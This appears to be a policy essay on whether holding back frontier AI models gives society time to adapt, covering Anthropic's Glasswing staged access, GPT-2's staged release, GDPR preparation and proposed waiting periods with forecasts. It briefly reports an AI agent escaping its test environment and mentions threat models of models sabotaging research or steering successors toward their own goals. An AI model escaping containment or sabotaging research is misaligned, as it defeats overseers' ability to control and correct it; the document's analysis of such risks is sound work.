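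A security team can do a lot with a warning before a model is released, but a teacher who needs a year of lessons with one model to learn what works would gain more from a longer interval between releases.

### What people can do without the new model

While a model is held back, people keep adapting to the models they already have. A school can keep rewriting its homework rules for today's chatbots, and a firm can keep reorganising a department around them. Some of this work also helps against the next model. In May 2026, while Claude Mythos was available only to selected partners, Anthropic released a security tool that used its public model Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that businesses used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

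Adapting to the withheld capability is harder. Some measures need neither the model nor any details about it. For example, requiring a second proof of identity at login hinders intruders whichever model they use. But a bank considering whether to replace an old payment system wants to know whether the new model can break into it. And if only the new model can find a particular flaw, somebody has to run that model on the software.

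Effects that appear only in everyday use are harder still to prepare for, which is part of OpenAI's case for gradual deployment.

### Who had Mythos, and for how long

The launch statement for the programme, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists 11 partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, Claude Mythos Preview. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks when the programme was announced on 7 April, so their head start was longer than the 63 days between the announcement and the general release of Claude Fable 5.

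Others had much less time. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, would join the project once they met Anthropic's security requirements. The general release of Fable 5 came a week later, so a water company in this second group had at most seven days with Mythos beforehand, although water companies are probably slower than Google to secure their systems.

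The end of the hold was also hard to predict. In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. An organisation outside the programme that believed this would have expected general release to be more than a week away.

### How many flaws defenders fixed

Within about six weeks of the launch, one partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of which it considered serious. Another, the security company Palo Alto Networks, issued a release with more than five times as many patches as usual. Todd (2026), in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, cites a later survey in which some of the partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Fewer than half of those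 surveyed disclosed how many they had patched, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the flaws they fixed.

Public data is better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and publishes a running count. The figures below come from Anthropic's May update, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026).

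| Date | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Patched, as a share of those reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,560 | 421 | 16% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Only 97 of the 629 known patches existed on 22 May, 18 days before the general release, so most probably came after the period meant to give defenders a head start.

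Checking and reporting flaws delayed fixes more than writing patches did. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos had found, but first somebody had to reproduce the flaw, judge how dangerous it was, check whether a fix already existed and write a report. According to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October and reviewed only about 6,000. In June, the security data company VulnCheck had estimated that reporting the whole backlog at the early pace would take about 2.4 years.

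Flaws remain just as dangerous while they wait in a queue. Maintainers had already patched 18 flaws by the time Anthropic reported them, and the number of findings Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. When several researchers can find the same flaw independently, a criminal may be able to find it too.

Maintainers also had backlogs, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, checked five flaws that Anthropic had called confirmed and upheld only one, which was minor. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Stenberg judged 19 of 34 later findings not to be vulnerabilities. Other projects may have received a smaller share of false alarms, since reviewers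 confirmed over 90% of the findings they checked, but maintainers still have to spend time identifying each false alarm.

Sources disagree about how badly the repairs went. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". By its count, maintainers fixed just 15 more flaws between September and November. Cornelißen points out that 217 is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public register, while Anthropic's dashboard also counts patches by maintainers who never answered the report. On that measure, maintainers patched 208 more flaws in the same two months. The dashboard's count is better for judging adaptation because it includes patches that nobody recorded in the register. It still leaves out the repairs that companies such as Microsoft made to their own software.

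Even so, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June, with good reason, that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Withholding details is normal while a flaw remains unpatched. The software industry usually allows 90 days between finding a flaw and publishing it, which is longer than the 63 days from the launch to the general release. Anthropic plans to shorten the period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026).

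Money may have been part of the problem. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for running Mythos and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners could use the credits to find flaws and write patches, but not to pay volunteers to read reports.

### What happened at wider release

The general release on 9 June did not give everyone the capability that had worried Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* explains that Fable 5 had safeguards against answering questions about cybersecurity and biology, and that a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered them instead. As long as those safeguards worked, the public could use the new model's other abilities but not its hacking ability, so defenders could keep using their head start after the release.

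Three days later, the US government used export controls to suspend access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for defenders, which has fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), a group of government-approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. For much of June, then, the hold allowed no staged access. Defenders lost Anthropic's newest model along with everyone else, and any work that needed it had to stop or switch to an older one.

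In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing with a permanent programme with three levels of access. Small organisations such as regional hospitals can apply for the broadest level, while companies that test power grids or telephone networks can get a version with fewer restrictions. Todd reports a test of these levels using simulated multi-stage attacks. The public model refused every time, the version for ordinary defenders was blocked in 46 of 50 attempts, and the version for professional attack testers completed 34 of 50.

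The head start also ended sooner than Anthropic expected. In June, the company thought many other companies would have models like Mythos in six to 12 months, but the open-weight GLM-5.3 came out in August.

There has been no known wave of attacks using the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck has linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of real attacks using only two of them, which is roughly the usual rate. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much holding the model back helped, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with an unrestricted Mythos in April.

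### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019. It announced the model on 14 February but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. Anyone could study a weaker version while OpenAI held back the strongest one, and it shared the larger versions early with a few research partners.

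OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what the partners learned over those nine months. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by different versions of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Most of the increase came with the 774-million version, released in August, so releasing the full model added little to this risk. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

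Other researchers worked on recognising the model's writing. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) used the small public version of GPT-2 to build *GLTR*, a tool that highlights how predictable each word of a text is. It raised people's success at spotting machine-written text from 54% to 72%. In May, OpenAI published a large collection of texts from all four versions, so researchers could study the full model's writing without having the model. By November, OpenAI had a detector that was about 95% accurate, which it considered not accurate enough to use without other evidence.

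Holding back the full GPT-2 model produced useful knowledge but few working defences. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full model, so there was little pressure to build defences. Some of the knowledge also became outdated. A detector that OpenAI launched in January 2023 for newer models recognised only 26% of AI-written text in the company's own evaluation, and OpenAI withdrew it that July.

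OpenAI did not fully control when the full-size GPT-2 became available. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own replication of it, which they said used about $50,000 worth of computing.

### Waiting for the next version

The cases so far concern what people can do during a hold. Their choices also depend on what they expect to happen next.

In *On Technological Expectations* (1976), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg explained why a sensible firm may refuse a new technology that is already better than its old one. If the firm expects a further improvement soon, buying now could leave it with equipment that quickly loses its value. People may therefore adopt a technology more slowly when they expect it to improve faster.

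Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological Expectations and Adoption of Improved Technology*, modeled this mathematically. Better versions of a technology appear at uncertain times, and a firm has to pay each time it upgrades. The best policy is to upgrade once the gap between the firm's technology and the best available one exceeds a threshold, which is higher when the firm expects rapid improvement. If some time passes without a new version, the firm may lower its expectations and buy a version it had earlier turned down.

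Longer intervals between releases could speed up adaptation by giving firms time to recover the cost of reorganising around each model. Suppose a firm can reorganise its customer service around the current AI model for $60,000. This would save $10,000 a month, but the firm would have to redo the work when the next model arrives. If the next model arrives after four months, the firm would save only $40,000, so it would wait. If it arrives after seven months, the firm would save $70,000, so reorganising would be worthwhile.

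A release hold alone would not help this firm after the first delay, because the interval then goes back to four months. Announcing the hold could make things worse, because a firm that hears a much better model is coming in three months has a new reason to put off using the current one.

This argument has limits. A firm doesn't wait forever, because the benefit of upgrading grows as better models appear. If a later model would save the same firm $16,000 a month, reorganising would pay off within four months. Some kinds of adaptation also don't need redoing with every model. A hospital's offline backups are just as useful after the next release, so it has no reason to delay making them.

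Whether waiting is harmful depends on what people postpone. A company may be safer if it delays giving an AI agent access to customers' records, but it stays exposed for longer if it delays installing a tool that looks for weaknesses in its software.

### Two years to prepare for the GDPR

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is a good test of whether organisations prepare early when they know what is coming. It entered into force in May 2016 but applied only from 25 May 2018, so organisations had the full text and an exact date two years ahead. Large companies also knew they could be fined up to 4% of their worldwide annual turnover.

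Some large companies began preparing for GDPR early, but most smaller organisations did not. Microsoft said shortly before the deadline that more than 1,600 of its engineers had worked on GDPR projects. In a UK government survey from late 2017, when about three quarters of the transition period had passed, only 38% of businesses had heard of the law. Of those, 27% had made changes because of it, or about one in ten of all businesses. About half of the around 1,000 American and European companies in a Ponemon Institute survey published in April 2018 expected to be ready on time.

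The clearest evidence of a last-minute rush comes from websites. In *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tracked more than 6,000 popular sites across the EU. Of the sites that already had a privacy policy, 72.6% updated it close to the deadline, and progress slowed afterwards.

Public authorities were also late. In May 2018, 17 of the 24 regulators that replied to a Reuters survey said they lacked the funding, or would initially lack the powers, to enforce the law.

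Leaving a task until the deadline can be reasonable when it is short, as rewriting a privacy policy often is, but it is a serious problem when the task takes a year and people discover this with a month to go. The GDPR experience suggests that with a much longer transition, many organisations would have started later instead of preparing more thoroughly.

A hold on an AI model would probably give companies even less reason to start preparing early than the GDPR did. Holds so far have had no fixed end date, nobody fines a company for being unprepared when a model comes out, and the developer can't describe the coming danger as exactly as a law describes a duty. But a company that fears an attack has its own reason to prepare, whereas many companies may have seen the GDPR as paperwork.

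### Buterin on urgency

If effort matters as much as time, a short delay at the right moment could be worth a great deal. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this argument in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025). He proposes that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical time, so that humanity can prepare. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

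Under the proposal, chips for large-scale AI would need new approval every week from several international bodies to keep running. Each approval would apply to all such chips at once, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines and leave their own on. Ordinary laptops would be exempt. Buterin sees this as a fallback in case legal liability for AI developers and users proves too weak, and would use it only after signs of serious danger.

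"Hundredfold" is a figure of speech, but the contrast between the neglected US mask stockpile and the rush for a COVID-19 vaccine suggests that urgency can make a very large difference. However, urgency can't do much to shorten a child's schooling.

Buterin's proposal would also slow defenders who rely on AI. With a tenth of the computing power or less, they could run fewer models to search for flaws, write patches or design vaccines. A release hold with staged access avoids this, because the partners can run the new model as much as they like.

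Urgency is also hard to keep up. Buterin's reduction would happen once, in response to a visible danger, whereas a rule that delayed every model by three months would soon become routine. Organisations might then treat each hold as the normal wait before a product launch.

Announcing that a model is being held back can itself create urgency. Anthropic says that Project Glasswing prompted many other organisations to search their own software for vulnerabilities with models that were already public. They had not used the more dangerous model and were responding to the news that it existed. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because companies rarely withhold a model over its hacking ability, so the decision was likely to attract attention.

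### When a hold produces adaptation

People are most likely to adapt while a model is held back if the developer says early what it can do and those who have to respond can check that claim. A hospital that receives only a vague warning that a model is dangerous cannot tell which of its systems to secure first. It could learn this from a demonstration on similar equipment, without access to the model.

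If the response requires the model itself, the developer has to give it to those who can repair the weaknesses it finds, early enough for them to finish. Slower organisations should then get access before the fastest ones, or at least at the same time. With Mythos, most hospitals and utilities got access last.

Adaptation also needs people to do the work. A developer that plans a three-month hold could estimate beforehand how many flaws its partners will find, how many reports reviewers can check in a week, and how many patches maintainers can write. If reviewers can check 500 reports a month and the model produces 5,000, holding the model back for another month would help far less than adding reviewers.

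A known earliest release date would give organisations a deadline and help them plan. But experience with the GDPR suggests that many would still wait until shortly before the deadline, so intermediate targets would be useful for tasks that take months. For instance, a government could require power companies to test their backups by the middle of the hold.

Finally, holding a model back helps only while the capability stays scarce. If a rival releases an equivalent model without safeguards in the second month, extending the hold into a third month protects nobody and may keep ordinary defenders from using the model.

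These conditions are easiest to meet in cybersecurity, where a model can reveal a specific flaw that a specific person can fix. They are much harder to meet in a school or a labour market. A teacher can't try out lessons with a model that nobody in the class can use, and a trainee accountant can't tell from a model's test results which tasks employers will still need a person to do.

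## How the proposed intervals were chosen

Proposed delays to frontier AI range from 10 days to nine months, and some people want many years. Nobody seems to have derived any of these lengths from the time workers, schools or hospitals need to adapt. Most proposals aim to leave time for safety work or to slow recursive self-improvement, and several of the numbers are presented as first guesses.

### Six months in 2023

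The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

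The letter's last paragraph calls for a long "AI summer" in which people benefit from the systems that already exist and "give society a chance to adapt", but it gives no specific length. The six months were instead meant for laboratories and outside experts to develop shared safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter contains no calculation to show that this would take six months rather than three or twelve.

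The signatories also wanted developers to help policymakers set up new regulators, liability rules and well-funded institutions to deal with economic and political disruption. These would help society adapt but take longer than six months to put in place. In September 2023, when the pause would have ended, EU legislators had not yet agreed on the AI Act, and only about one in 20 US school districts had an AI policy for students.

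Amodei objected to the pause proposed in 2023 because he saw no good use for the time. In September 2026, he wrote that the question was always "What would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own, seriously deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying alignment with such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

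The letter did give an answer, protocols and institutions, so the dispute is about whether it was a good one. The objection applies only to alignment research. Schools, for example, could find out how pupils were using ChatGPT for homework without a model capable of deception. The proposed pause affected only training, so GPT-4 would have stayed in use. Schools and firms could have spent the six months getting used to it, but the letter offered them no plan for doing so.

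### Waiting periods for AI research

The 2026 proposals mostly restrict how developers may use a new model in their own research. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out four options for US regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. One would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training "perhaps 9 months" earlier. They call this their best guess, and they had spent most of a week on the whole set of ideas.

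Lifland and colleagues acknowledge many reasons to slow frontier AI, but they consider only existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The nine-month lag would lengthen the period in which AI speeds up its own development. It would also delay the point when a model could sabotage research or make its successor serve the model's own goals.

A lag of this kind can be based on a model's age or its ability, as elifland and romeo explain. A company might be limited to models at least nine months old, or it might be allowed to use newer ones that are no more capable than its best model of nine months ago. The second rule would let researchers switch to a cheaper or safer model of the same ability.

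In November, annawang suggested a much shorter wait for safety testing, which would start at 10 days and could rise to 90 as faults become harder to find. The wait would begin when a developer sent an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of a model. Staff could continue training that version during the wait. The auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific emergency, such as a harmful model that is already causing damage.

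annawang decided against also blocking the training of the next version, partly because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing. Another worry was that researchers would keep discovering better methods during the delay, so capability would jump when training resumed. Such a jump would also be bad for adaptation.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. AI companies have used models for routine research tasks for years, so Amodei wants a principled way to distinguish that use from models building their successors without people. He suggests a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a developer could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later models. A government agency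 could then lengthen the period substantially.

Amodei therefore presents the 60-to-90-day wait as a starting value for controlling the speed of automated research. On that reasoning, an agency would lengthen the wait if automated research were moving too fast, but not because displaced workers were having trouble finding jobs.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the period could grow over time. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) says the company is unwilling to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other rivals will do the same. If so, competition helped determine the length of the 14-day period.

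The length of Anthropic's training delay depends on work inside the company. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei mainly wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay beyond six weeks if necessary. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei said the company aimed to hold itself to a higher standard of safety.

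Patel's proposal is the most closely connected to adaptation. In December he suggested 90 days of public use as an amendment to Amodei's waiting period. He hopes this will alert the public and governments, help with alignment, prevent one company from gaining too much power and make the race less intense. But 90 days is the upper end of Amodei's range, and Patel does not tie it to how long the public or a government takes to respond.

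| Proposal | Length | What it delays | Main reason | Does the length come from an adaptation time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | At least 6 months | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing safety protocols | No; the letter mentions adaptation but gives no time for it |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Perhaps 9 months | Use of new models in AI research | Reducing existential risk | No; a best guess |
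| annawang, November 2026 | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Internal use beyond safety testing | Finding faults | No; it would rise as faults become harder to find |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | 60 to 90 days at first | Use of new models to improve later ones | Preventing full recursive self-improvement | No; a starting value that an agency could raise |
| Anthropic's experiment, November 2026 | 14 days | Use of new models to improve later ones | A first step towards the same limit | No |
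| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Pretraining of the next model | Security and alignment | No; it depends on the company's own work |
| Patel, December 2026 | At least 90 days of public use | Use of the model to build its successor | Alignment, public awareness and weaker races | No; it builds on Amodei's proposal |

The 2023 letter and Anthropic's training delay postpone models that do not exist yet, and the other five proposals limit what a developer does with a new model in-house. None of them holds back the release of a finished model, so they give society extra time only if they delay later models.

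### How much later the next models would arrive

Forecasters have tried to estimate how much Amodei's waiting period would delay AI development. Lifland calculated the delay for two milestones, and Gould and Bostock calculated it for superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
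| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure the delay to different milestones. Both come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, AI research is fully automated when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. AI that can do nearly all white-collar work comes later, and superintelligence later still. A waiting period slows the research behind each new AI model, so the delays add up.

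Suppose, using invented numbers, that the newest model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the model from 60 days earlier makes it 1.8 times as fast. Work that takes 300 days with the newest model takes 333 days with the older one, a loss of 33 days. Later, the newest model might make research ten times as fast, and the model from 60 days earlier six times as fast. Work that takes 60 days with the newest model would take 100 days with the older one, a loss of 40 days.

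The total in this example is limited because research continues during the wait and because, as Gould and Bostock point out, the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

The first days of a wait seem to add the most delay. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days, while each day of a 60-day wait delays it by 2.1. Even if the lower figure held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. Gould and Bostock therefore conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he says could greatly reduce the risk. Of the waits in the first table, only the nine-month lag looks long enough.

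Lifland's estimates rest on favourable assumptions. For the longer wait, he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models. For the 14-day wait, he assumes that developers maintain it throughout the period of rapid progress, though Anthropic has so far adopted it only as an experiment.

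The effect of the six-week training delay is much smaller. Because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research, Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial", since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks while hardly changing when the world gets the next dangerous capability.

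All these forecasts depend on uncertain estimates of how fast AI would advance if it were not delayed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts after METR estimated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. The most bullish of them had recently put the chance of fully automated AI research before 2029 at 50%. By November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

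Another forecast, *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), adapts the AI Futures Project's model by changing how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a measured improvement is useful in the real world. If this skill improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything arrives in June 2027. If it improves a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. That 20-month difference is at least four times the delay Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day wait.

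For workers, these dates mark only when AI becomes able to do a job. A delay of a few months, like the six-month gaps considered earlier, would give very few displaced workers enough time to change occupation.

### The case for years

Lifland and Häggström both think a few months is far too short. Lifland wants many years of slowdown because he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. The United States does not lead China by that much, so he thinks a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

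Häggström focuses on Anthropic's 14 days. If six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its models, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. That is more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days, because Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that progress stops completely during each wait. He also suspects that six generations is too many, which would make the gain even smaller. He thinks Anthropic should stop whether or not its competitors do.

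These arguments are about safety. If researchers found a reliable way to align superintelligent AI next year, Lifland's main reason for a long slowdown would disappear, but displaced workers would still need time to find new jobs.

### Dates and conditions

A calendar rule is relatively easy to enforce. An auditor can check when a developer registered a model and when staff began using it, without judging how dangerous the model is. But the time runs out whether or not anyone has used that time. A rule based on conditions avoids this, but somebody has to decide when the conditions hold.

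Lifland and colleagues describe this problem when discussing the option they consider ideal. Independent assessors would estimate how much risk each company's work creates, and the company would have to stay below a limit, such as a 1% existential risk per month. A developer with good safety evidence could then move faster than under a fixed lag. But risk estimates are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them. Other options, such as limits on computing power, require less judgment. elifland and romeo tentatively prefer a cap on the share of computing power used to make models more capable, ideally combined with a lag.

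Amodei wants conditions as well as a waiting period. Ortutay reports that his legislative outline includes blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic's own pause on general release is similar. It is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause has no fixed length, and Anthropic decides when to end it.

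Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, proposes that AI companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research, rather than setting an interval in days. This would tie a model's internal use to its public release, which are now separate decisions. If a developer held a model back so that hospitals could prepare, it could not use the model to build a successor in the meantime. The public would get a longer gap between models, but the developer would also have a strong reason to end the hold early.

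In OpenAI's November statement, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, do not propose an interval either. Besides the "evolving limits" on superintelligence described earlier, they would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold.

As a common measure of capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which depends on how well a model predicts text:

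perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave each word that actually came next. If it gave every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A model that gave them a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5 and predicts better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

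OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that the statement does not specify where that threshold should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen if one did not. The education technology writer Stephen Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits. That may be too harsh. Although a company's promise to respect limits means little until someone sets them, OpenAI has already stopped work once without a rule requiring it. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its test environment.

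The closest OpenAI comes to a condition about society is Altman's comment, quoted by Landymore, that the limits could rise "as human capabilities grow". However, more capable people are not necessarily better protected. An engineer who uses AI to design a bridge twice as fast is more capable, but the local power company may still have no working backups. Perplexity can't be used to detect this because it measures only the model.

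A law could also let officials decide how fast AI capabilities may grow. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require such limits, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, twice as long as the longest interval in the first table. Officials would still need a basis for choosing the limits, and measured adaptation times could provide one.

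### Deriving an interval from adaptation

To base an interval on adaptation, a regulator would have to choose a sector, measure how long it takes to prepare, and decide how to tell when it is ready.

The length of the interval depends largely on which sector it is based on. Mozilla can ship a browser fix in about a week, while a new school curriculum can take 13 years to reach every year group. No single interval, including an average, suits both. A regulator would do better to look for important sectors that are unprepared now but could be ready after a delay of a few months. Hospitals that need to isolate old machines from the rest of their network may be one example.

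The regulator would then have to decide what share of the sector should be ready. For the firewalls and similar devices in Verizon's data, an interval based on the median repair time would be about a month, while one long enough for organisations to fix 90% of the flaws could be more than a year. That choice means weighing the risk to the slowest organisations against the delay for everyone else.

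Once the regulator has a lead time, the calculation is simple:

length of hold = time needed to prepare − warning before the planned release

Suppose 90% of hospitals can isolate their old machines within 150 days of learning what a new model can do. If the developer demonstrates the danger 60 days before the planned release, the hospitals need a 90-day hold. If extra technicians cut the preparation time to 75 days, a 15-day hold is enough. If the developer gives 150 days' warning, no hold is necessary.

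The hold is also useful only while the capability stays scarce. If an equivalent open-weight model is likely to appear 60 days after the planned release, the hospitals would have to make up the other 30 days with an earlier warning or faster work.

This calculation gives the length of one release hold. Setting a regular release interval would require a similar calculation for each new level of capability, because the next model may threaten different systems. The developer would also have to slow the training of later models, as the example timetable showed.

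A readiness test should measure what people can do rather than what they have bought or written. For hospitals, inspectors could disconnect a sample of systems with little notice and check whether staff can keep treating patients and restore records from backups. Counting hospitals that have a cybersecurity policy would be cheaper but much less informative, because staff may not know what the policy says, just as teachers in some school districts could not find their AI guidelines.

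Neither the organisations under test nor the developer should decide when the hold ends. A profession that fears competition from AI might have a reason to remain unready, and a developer that wants to sell its model has a reason to declare everyone ready. An independent body could run the test, and the law could set a latest release date in case the sector never passes. That date would also prevent one badly run hospital group from indefinitely delaying a useful model for everyone else.
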